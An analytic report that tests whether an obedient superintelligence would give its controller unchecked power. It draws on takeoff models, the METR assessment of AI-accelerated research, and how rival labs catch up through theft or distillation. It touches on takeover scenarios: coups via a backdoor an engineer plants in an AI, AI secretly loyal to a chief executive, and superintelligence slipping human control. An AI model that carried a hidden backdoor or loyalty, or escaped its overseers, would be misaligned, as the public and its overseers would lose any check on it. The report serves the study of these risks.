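# Would command of an aligned superintelligence confer an unchecked decisive advantage?

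## The argument for a permanent ban and the premise it rests on

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of cognitive work. In the narrow sense used here, it is aligned if it reliably does what its controller intends, whether or not that is good for anyone else. The controller is the person, company, government or coalition whose instructions the AI follows. Most of the public argument about superintelligence is about whether anyone could align it at all. A smaller literature covers what would follow if someone did, and some of its writers conclude that nobody should build even an obedient superintelligence, because of the power it would give to whoever commanded it.

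Set out in steps, the case for a permanent ban goes like this:

1. An aligned superintelligence does what its controller intends.
2. Its controller would therefore hold power that nobody could check.
3. Nobody should hold such power.
4. Once the system exists, no institution could reliably prevent someone from holding it.
5. So nobody should ever build one.

This report grants step 1 and tests step 2. "Unchecked" means that no other actor, at home or abroad, can block the power, punish its use or take it away. The "therefore" in step 2 relies on several unstated assumptions. Obedience alone gives a controller very little, since plenty of people already command obedient software. To gain unchecked power, the controller also needs a lead over everyone else's AI. That lead has to widen, survive copying and theft, turn into weapons, wealth or factories, and then hold against anyone who tries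 to resist. These are all empirical conditions, and any of them might not hold.

Step 4 differs from step 2 in timing. Step 2 is about someone who already commands the system, whom no person or institution can check. Step 4 is the claim that no arrangement people made beforehand, such as shared command, inspections or a treaty, could reliably keep everyone out of that position.

### Refusing even an obedient system

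The online essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, from spring 2023, makes one of the plainest cases against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Its author writes that "we should just not build AGI" and recommends developing specialised tools instead, which leave people to set the goals. The argument applies even if the AI is aligned, because an aligned system would faithfully remake the world according to its creator's values. The author lists the possible creators: an authoritarian state, a corporation with rules drafted by committee around its profits, an ideologue, a kind person with blind spots and, only at the end, a kind person who somehow gets everything right.

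The same essay includes a thought experiment about consent. Someone is about to switch on an aligned AGI. Each of the eight billion people alive walks past, hears a calm explanation of what will happen, and may shoot that person without penalty. For nearly all of them, the AGI would be aligned with somebody else, and the author guesses that the person at the button would be dead before the hundredth visitor arrived.

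The forum post *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* predicts that superintelligent agents, "even aligned ones", would with high probability bring about a kind of existential catastrophe. Its concern is human autonomy, and that concern would remain even if everyone on Earth shared command of the AI equally, so its case for refusing superintelligence does not depend on step 2.

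Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (2025), a chapter of a longer essay, he argues that AGI would cause enormous trouble even if its makers could keep it "perfectly controlled and loyal". Other governments would foresee their own disempowerment and try to seize or destroy the system. The chapter concludes that "we must not build AGI".

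Neither the 2023 essay nor Aguirre's chapter quite calls for a permanent ban, though, and people more often come close to that position than hold it. The essay's last line is that people are not yet ready to hand over control "and perhaps we may never be". Aguirre allows that AGI might go well if its builders worked carefully, under an agreement among many stakeholders, and stopped it from developing into superintelligence. Aguirre thinks no institution today could house such a project without inviting attack, but adds in a note, "Perhaps we could build such an institution!"

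### Bans that can end, and bans for other reasons

The best-known call to prohibit superintelligence sets conditions for lifting the ban. The Future of Life Institute launched it as a statement in October 2025, with early signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which asks for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public buy-in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In a US poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

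Someone who holds the five-step argument should find these conditions too weak. Step 1 describes a controllable superintelligence, so scientific consensus on control would arrive just as the danger begins. Public buy-in would then be the only safeguard against the controller, and a public that agreed to the system one year might have no way to withdraw its agreement the next. In his comment on the statement, Bengio goes further than its text and calls for systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". A system that refused malicious orders would sometimes disobey, so it would not be aligned in the sense used here.

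Other proposals would only delay superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to hold it back until 2040. The group's researchers think that people cannot prevent the technology but can slow it enough for the world to prepare. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, is closer to this report's subject because it assumes that the AI companies keep control of what they build. Its author fears that the United States or China, or the two together, would then shut the rest of humanity out of further progress. Even so, the author argues for delay, concluding that "now is not the time".

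Aguirre also wrote the clearest denial of step 1, *Control Inversion* (2025), which defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that these abilities are essentially out of reach for superintelligence, even a perfectly aligned one, because of the gap in speed and complexity between it and people. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, retells the paper's main analogy, in which a chief executive runs at one fiftieth of the speed of the company. Whole working weeks go by each time the executive sleeps, and well-meaning staff find ways to route decisions around the executive. On this view the first builder "would not control or possess it for long if at all", so there is no controller whose power anyone needs to fear. Loss of control may be an excellent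 reason to ban superintelligence, but it is a different reason from the danger of a controller's power, and it no longer applies once one grants that the system obeys.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys expert opinion and identifies three doctrines that disagree about steps 1 and 2. The extinction doctrine denies step 1, holding that people will lose control of superintelligence. The replacement doctrine denies the most ambitious form of step 2. It holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the military and geopolitical order. The dominance doctrine accepts both steps, holding that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

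Some people in the dominance camp accept step 2 but dispute step 3. They want a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States to hold the lead and use it to press other countries into a non-proliferation regime. Amadori and colleagues note that these writers generally present this as a goal, without confidently predicting that the coalition would win.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singletons

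The vocabulary for step 2 comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to circumstances, so a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. It also cautions that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, because the dominating party may have to be safe from every present and future attack. For example, a state that could ruin all its rivals but would be ruined in return does not dominate them.

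Whether a superintelligence gives its controller a decisive advantage depends on how far it surpasses the AI, weapons and defences that other actors have at the time, not on how far it surpasses people or the AI of 2026.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. A singleton could arise from a decisive technological lead or from broad agreement.

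A singleton therefore need not give any person unchecked power. A democratic world republic would have no outside rival, yet its voters could still dismiss its officials. The objector fears a singleton in which the AI's controller is the top agency and no one below can dismiss that controller.

Bostrom explains well why a bad singleton would be worse than an ordinary tyranny. When one state among many goes bad, others may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Their technology may spread to it, and their example may inspire reform. None of this can happen when there is no other state, and Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable.

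Having a decisive advantage is separate from being willing to use it. Amadori and colleagues distinguish the two in their account of the dominance doctrine, in which a lead in AI becomes insurmountable, the leader turns it into a strategic advantage, and only then might the leader neutralise its opponents, by threat or by force. A government could gain this ability and choose not to use it, out of scruple or fear of the consequences. Step 2 concerns only the ability, so evidence about whether a particular leader is restrained or wants to rule the world neither supports nor undermines it.

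### Three strengths of the premise

People who say that a controller would hold unchecked power may mean quite different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

The most ambitious reading is world domination, in which the controller could impose its will on every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. The claim would be false if even one rival could still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation or had comparable AI.

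A more modest reading is domination of the controller's own society, where the controller could overrule the courts, legislature, army and voters of one country but not subdue foreign powers. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system subverts the existing political and military authorities. This could be an engineer who had planted a backdoor in the AI. Dominating one country takes far less than conquering the world, because domestic opponents generally have no nuclear arsenal and a controller inside the government starts with lawful powers that a foreign conqueror would have to win by force. A superintelligence might therefore be enough to dominate its controller's country even if it could not subdue the other great powers.

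On the weakest reading, several companies or governments would command superintelligences, with none supreme over the others, and everyone else would lose the means to refuse them. Aguirre's 2025 chapter describes something like this when it warns that AGI would probably concentrate power, "potentially more than that of nation states", in a small number of private interests that do not answer to the public. This power is not strictly unchecked, because the holders can block one another, but that would not necessarily protect anyone outside the group.

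The case for a permanent ban is strongest if the advantage in question is world domination, because the outside remedies on Bostrom's list then disappear. It is harder to make if the advantage is rule by a few, which can look like a more extreme form of existing inequalities that nobody proposes to cure by outlawing a technology forever. But even if no controller could conquer the world, a small group might still come to rule its own country.

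### Power that dominates without being used

If a controller could rule everyone but chose to leave them alone, it is not obvious what anyone would have lost. The republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) has an answer. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies that answer to superintelligence, drawing on Philip Pettit, the tradition's leading modern proponent.

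On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when it depends only on the interfering agent's judgement and nothing forces that agent to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. An agent can therefore dominate another without ever interfering. A kind owner may give a dog the run of the house, but the dog has it only as long as the owner allows. In the same way, Sparrow argues, a benevolent dictator who steps in only for people's good is still a dictator. Someone who thinks of liberty as the absence of interference will see no loss of freedom until the dictator acts.

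Under this definition, a government can interfere with people through laws without dominating them, if citizens can contest the laws and the government has to give way when it fails to convince them. Sparrow stresses that listening to citizens is not enough without a check on the government, and that the ultimate check is their capacity to overthrow it. Unchecked power is therefore very nearly what Pettit means by domination. This supports step 3 of the argument for a permanent ban without any forecast of how the controller would behave. A coalition of democracies that won the race and offered everyone generous terms would still dominate, because the terms would last only as long as its goodwill.

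Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would leave people living at its sufferance, like pets, and that anyone who takes the prospect seriously has strong reason to halt the research. Much of this carries over to a human controller, since Pettit's conditions don't depend on what sort of agent holds the capacity, and Sparrow's benevolent dictator is already human. The human case is simpler in one respect, because nobody can guarantee that a president or chief executive will never want to act against humanity. They may change their mind or be succeeded by someone worse. Sparrow has to consider a machine whose makers have given that guarantee, and admits that this case strains republican intuitions about liberty.

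The claim about capacity does not carry over to a human controller. Sparrow takes it from the literature on superintelligence, where writers take for granted that the machine could defeat any human attempt to limit it. Assuming the same of a human controller would mean assuming step 2. A controller has an ordinary human mind and needs other people's cooperation, at least until machines replace those people. Command can also, in principle, be shared among several people so that none of them can give the order alone. Republican theory explains why step 2 would matter if it were true, but offers no evidence that it is.

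The theory may also condemn too much. Nuclear-armed states can already devastate countries that cannot retaliate, and many employers have arbitrary power over their staff. Pettit's phrase "to the extent that" partly addresses this worry by making domination a matter of degree. But the usual republican remedy for a dominating government is to make it contestable, and few republicans would abolish government instead. Sparrow also concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should accept the status of pets. Domination therefore justifies a permanent ban only if the usual remedy is unavailable, which step 4 has to establish.

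### Why "never" needs more than "not yet"

Aguirre describes present conditions as a race among a handful of private companies, with little outside oversight, at a time of high geopolitical tension. A supporter of delay can argue that in such conditions even a modest chance of unchecked power may justify years of waiting, and that if the fear turns out to be mistaken, the world will have lost those years but can then proceed.

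A permanent ban also gives up the benefits for every later generation, so justifying it requires a claim about every later set of institutions. The advantage would have to arise even if superintelligence came slowly and in many countries at once, or under the kind of multilateral control proposed as a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. In an early note on singletons, Bostrom says one reason to want a singleton is that it could prevent one state or elite from gaining a decisive technological advantage and turning it against everyone else. A world body that existed before the technology might have shared the technology's benefits more fairly. If such a body is possible and its members can hold it to account, step 4 is false and the ban should end when the body is ready.

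The best reply to this is that institutions have to keep working, which makes "reliably" in step 4 a hard standard to meet. Suppose each year carries an independent 1% chance that somebody seizes sole command of the system. The chance of getting through a century without a seizure is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 0.1% a year it is about 90%, but with any constant annual risk, however small, a seizure becomes almost certain over a long enough period.

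This arithmetic assumes that the risk stays constant. If it instead started at 1% a year and halved every decade as people learned to guard the system, the chance of never suffering a seizure would be about 82%. The arithmetic also assumes that one seizure is final. Some countries recover from coups because other officers, citizens and states survive to reverse the result. A seizure of superintelligence would be final only if it gave the usurper power that none of these could undo, which is the claim in step 2.

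Anyone who supports a permanent ban must believe that institutions can always stop every government and company from building superintelligence, but that no institution could oversee a superintelligence that existed. These beliefs are compatible, because inspectors may find it easier to police large data centres than a controller who already has the system's help. How much easier depends on what the system can do for its controller, and how soon.

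A critic who replied beneath *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* wrote that its basic complaint would apply equally to industrialisation. The critic argued that if Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, another firm could build one that did whatever its customers wanted, and customers would buy that one. The critic suspected that the disagreement was about how an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, was likely to unfold. Anyone making the general case against AGI, the critic thought, probably had to show that the loop would run fast.

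## How a small lead in AI could become a large one

A lead in AI can be measured in time or in capability. The calendar lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at the same moment. While progress is steady, the two rise and fall together. Once AI does the research, progress may speed up, and the capability gap could then grow many times over while the calendar lead stays the same.

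### Takeoff speed and the usual lag

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the length of "takeoff", the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, with the usual lag between a leading project and the next one. In some historical cases that lag has been a few months to a few years, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of the relevant chapter. A project two years behind would go through nearly all of a decades-long takeoff alongside the leader, but if takeoff lasted a week, the leader would finish before that project started.

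Bostrom argues that a follower could begin its own takeoff before the leader had finished and still end up far behind. If takeoff speeds up as it goes, a project only slightly behind may still be in the slow early part of its takeoff when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Grace also published a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a better technology does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project with a $50 billion budget would need a rise of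 about 200-fold.

One reader replied that a project need not outproduce the whole economy, only the part that could stop it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. He did allow that if AI research went from a minor activity to the most valuable one on Earth, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%, but only if the change were fast and hardly anyone had expected it.

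### Out-inventing the rest of the world

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts Christiano's prediction that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. He argues that even then there is at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage if it chose to.

Kokotajlo starts by imagining a rating of countries' ability to make war, like the ratings of chess players. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have been rated 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. His example is Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. If a thirty-year lead gave that advantage in the past, and progress becomes ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between about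 4 months and 3 years should be enough.

The comparison may overstate the leader's advantage, because the Germany of 1939 would arrive in 1910 with aircraft and tanks already built, whereas an AI project thirty years ahead in research might have only designs. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian.

He then considers the objection that a leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answers with a toy model in which each project makes innovations at some rate and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use its own hoarded innovations and everything that has been published. The best-equipped project in the model is therefore the one that has hoarded the most, even if the others together invent far more. It only needs to innovate faster than the runner-up, and its lead grows every year.

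Hoarding innovations helps the leader more when a larger share of all innovations stays private. Suppose the leader hoards 12 innovations a year, the runner-up hoards 10, and both can use another 100 that are made public. After five years the leader is 10 innovations ahead, but the runner-up gains 110 a year and needs only about a month to reach the leader's present total. If only 10 innovations a year are made public, the runner-up gains 20 a year and needs six months. Hoarding therefore matters most in a field where the leading companies have largely stopped publishing.

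Kokotajlo notes that the toy model leaves out the intelligence explosion, which would make the gap grow faster because a project with more innovations would also innovate faster. The model also leaves out leaks, spies and products that rivals can copy. He doubts that leaks would speed up along with research, because people and their institutions would still be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also doesn't expect projects to face much more pressure to sell early, since AI companies already go years without a profit. England tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but he thinks whole economies leak far more than a single AI project would.

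The figures in his own scenario are weaker than he suggests. There, spying, sales and leaks cut the leader's one-year lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At ten to a hundred times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his thirty-year mark only if history ran at least sixty times faster.

Followers could also pool their work and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo expects this to be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project that might win. This weakens the case that the winner's power would be unchecked, because a coalition's members may be able to restrain one another.

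*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a company could turn a small lead into a large one without a long period of secrecy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years, so their products were fairly interchangeable. If AI came to accelerate AI research enormously, a lead of the same few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. Cotra sees "a good chance" that a company slightly ahead at that point would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

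The company could then sell its AI to the government, whose police and armed forces would come to depend on a system that might be loyal to the chief executive. Or the company could keep the system for itself and use it as a superintelligent workforce to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra says all of this depends heavily on how fast takeoff is. She also proposes ways to prevent it, which are relevant to the question of who inside a country could stop a controller.

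### A three-month lead, worked through

Suppose a follower always reaches each level of AI three months after the leader. The capability gap between them is then the progress the leader has made in the past three months. If the leader's research runs at the old, human-driven pace, the gap is 3 months' worth of progress. If it runs twice as fast, the gap is 6 months' worth at the old pace, and if it runs ten times as fast, the gap is 30 months' worth.

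The gap grows gradually to 30 months of progress and later shrinks. The table shows a leader whose research runs ten times as fast for one year and then returns to the old pace. The follower goes through the same acceleration three months later. Levels are in months of progress at the old pace, counted from the follower's starting level.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's level | Follower's level | Capability gap |
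|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | 30 |
| 12 | 123 | 93 | 30 |
| 13 | 124 | 103 | 21 |
| 14 | 125 | 113 | 12 |
| 15 | 126 | 123 | 3 |

Between months 3 and 12, both developers improve very quickly and the gap stays at 30. It would keep growing only if the leader's research kept getting faster. After month 12, the follower closes nearly all of the gap within three months. A controller who wanted to turn this lead into lasting power would have about nine months while the gap was at its largest.

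The example assumes that each level of AI speeds up the follower's research as much as it did the leader's. If the follower has fewer chips and its research speeds up only fivefold, it needs two years to make the progress the leader made in one, and finishes 15 months behind instead of 3. The lead in calendar time has then widened too, and it doesn't shrink when the acceleration ends.

The opposite can happen if the leader sells its best model. Rivals' researchers then start using the same AI on the same day, and everyone speeds up together. The gap stays at 3 months' worth of progress, and at ten times the speed the follower covers that in about nine days. For the gap to widen, therefore, the leader has to keep its best research AI to itself for at least part of the time. Developers already do this to some extent: in November 2026 Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential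 RSI in 2027*, quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for AI improving AI.)

### When acceleration feeds itself

In the table the speed-up simply arrives and ends. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines when it would sustain itself. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, starts from a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles the same chips do twice as much work. Then A grows at the rate

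dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, which makes twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done. The exponent β is above 0 and allows for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out.

With a fixed human workforce, this model does not produce even steady exponential growth. When AI does the research, however, the workforce grows along with A, because more efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Labour is then the computing power C multiplied by A. If C stays constant, the equation becomes

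dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

At r = 1, efficiency grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the acceleration sustains itself. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. r equals 1 when λ equals β, because the extra labour from each improvement then exactly offsets the greater difficulty of the next. Some economists instead define r as λ/β, which also passes 1 at that point.

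The value of r also determines what happens to a fixed calendar lead. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and the follower is three months behind, which makes the leader's AI roughly 1.4 times as efficient at the start. After ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, the model gives these results:

| r | Time taken for ten doublings | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
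| 0.8 | About 10 years | 1.1 times |
| 1.0 | 5 years | 1.4 times |
| 1.2 | Just under 3 years | 3.2 times |

So a fairly small difference in r determines whether the gap widens or nearly closes. Even with r below 1, the arrival of AIs that can do research would add a lot of labour at once, and progress would jump before it slowed. The gap would widen for a while and then shrink.

Ord's derivation shows that r could exceed 1 but doesn't establish that it does. Estimates of r rely on values of λ and β inferred from years when people did most of the research, and those values may change once AI does it. The variable A measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could work on making its successors more intelligent as well as more efficient. The difference between quantity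 and intelligence matters for a controller's power, because a rival with three times as many chips could match a leader whose only advantage was running three times as many copies.

Ord's main objection to the usual models is that they treat improvement as continuous over time. This is why the equation sends A to infinity on a particular date when r is above 1, although Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Real AI improves in steps, since somebody has to design, train and test each system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, and proves that A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If it never falls below some minimum, even a week, A cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, no matter how much each step adds.

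In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop in which each improvement takes less time than the last. AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If the pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would happen within four years of the start. Ord considers it highly unlikely that real generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, given how long it takes to train a model or produce a new kind of chip.

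A lead could still widen. With a constant generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, and on Ord's analysis it normally would be. Ord warns that self-improvement could widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he considered an explosion credible but thought self-improvement probably wouldn't set one off.

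### Waiting for experiments

In Ord's simple equation, labour is the only input to research. But a company with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on its own chips, which takes time. If a fifth of the work is experiments that AI cannot shorten, research can never run more than five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. A three-month lead would then amount to at most 15 months of progress at the old pace. To reach the tenfold speed in the worked example, a company would have to reduce these experiments to a tenth of the work or less.

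Better judgement about which experiments to run would raise the limit. If AI could learn as much from half as many experiments, for example, they would take a tenth of the original time instead of a fifth, and the limit would rise from five times the original speed to ten. Computing power therefore need not set a fixed limit on the speed of research, although some large training runs may have no substitute that uses less of it.

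The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader criticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported, partly because ideas tend to get harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the question open in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), citing both Thorstad's paper and a 2025 rejoinder by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson. They note that computing power and data seem to bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Returns from better algorithms might not diminish if each new system found gains about as large as the last one did.

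### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, working roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

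METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The published measurement behind this estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

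At a pace of 1.9, the three-month lead in the worked example would be worth 5.7 months of progress at the old rate, which is more than three but far less than 30. The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which would make the same lead worth 4.2 months. METR said the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

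METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

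Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. The redactions fit Kokotajlo's toy model rather well, since Anthropic was withholding findings that it thought would help its rivals.

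A decisive advantage depends more on whether the pace of progress keeps rising than on whether it has doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz repeats the finding but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge it. He also points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone. Without the internal models, someone could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model brought a single jump and progress otherwise continued at the same rate.

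Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR separately judged that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

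Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the value of r, which is uncertain. A company whose AI does a growing share of the work can double its pace even if r is below 1, because the AI adds to its labour. METR's published figures therefore support the first stage of the argument, in which AI speeds up research and a lead of a given number of months becomes worth more. They are much weaker evidence on whether each improvement will make the next one come faster.

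METR also compared Anthropic with its own past, using tasks with clear answers and benchmarks on which its models already scored close to the maximum. A company could pull ahead on these and still have little advantage in the kind of work needed to win a war or run a country.

### How many steps ahead

Even a large gap need not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number successive levels of AI capability CL-1, CL-2 and so on. People who want their country to race seem to imagine some level, CL-N, that would give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, even a rival at CL-(N−1). Progress may instead be continuous enough that no single step gives such an advantage. A country with very advanced AI might dominate one that had only the AI of 2025, yet fail to dominate one slightly behind the frontier. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader might need to be at CL-30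 while its competitors were still at CL-15.

They argue that the gap would have to be wide, because the history of earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics may limit how quickly AI could supply them. On this view, a country could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent, whether through new kinds of weapons or much better strategy, only if it gained a very large lead quickly. Theft and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the leader's outputs, would make such a lead harder to keep.

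Ord's generation time allows a rough estimate of how fast a developer would have to improve to get fifteen levels ahead. If each level is one generation of AI, a developer with a three-month lead would have to complete a generation every six days. If it took three months per generation, it would be only one level ahead. That gap could be larger if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last, or if the developer's lead in time grew because it had more chips. At one generation a month, it would be three levels ahead, and its controller's power over a rival would depend on whether three levels were enough.

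## How rivals catch up with the leading AI

The worked example assumed a follower three months behind. A real follower's lag depends on what it can learn, copy or steal, and on how many chip it has. That lag determines how long a controller would have to use a lead.

### What a follower can get

Catching up often involves no copying. The leading companies read the same published research and hire people with much the same training, so one of them may work out for itself what another already knows. It needs computing power to do so, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

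(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Under this formula, a follower with equally good researchers but a tenth of the leader's research chips would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed. Once AI does the research on those same chips, the follower also has only a tenth of the labour, and its speed drops to 10% of the leader's. Automation would therefore make rediscovery much slower for anyone short of chips.

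Published hints can spare a follower many failed experiments. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. It did not publish how o1 was made, but every competitor then knew that the approach worked. The research group Epoch AI finds that o1 led the group's Epoch Capabilities Index for a little over three months. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for as long.

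Staff who change employers take knowledge that isn't in published papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a huge training run from crashing. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Both companies are based in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. However, a departing researcher's knowledge goes out of date, and it does so sooner when research is faster.

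A company can use distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers, to come close to the stronger model on the kinds of task those answers cover. But it doesn't learn how the leader built the stronger model, and it can copy only what the leader lets outsiders use, so a company that relied on distillation alone would generally stay behind.

A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the whole model at once. It still needs chips to run the model and doesn't necessarily get the code, data or experience that would help build the next one. Its lag behind the leader falls to zero on the day of the theft, then grows again unless it can do research as fast as the leader or steal again.

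When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can lawfully download them and, with the right hardware, run the model, modify it or use it to train another. Even a country with no AI company of its own can then be only as far behind the leading AI as the best open-weight model is, if it can get the chips.

If a leader stopped selling its best AI, rivals could no longer distill it and would get fewer hints from it. They would still rediscover its methods, and staff or thieves could still pass on its secrets. Over the past few years the leaders sold nearly everything they made, so the public record from that period reflects unusually good conditions for followers.

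### The gaps in late 2026

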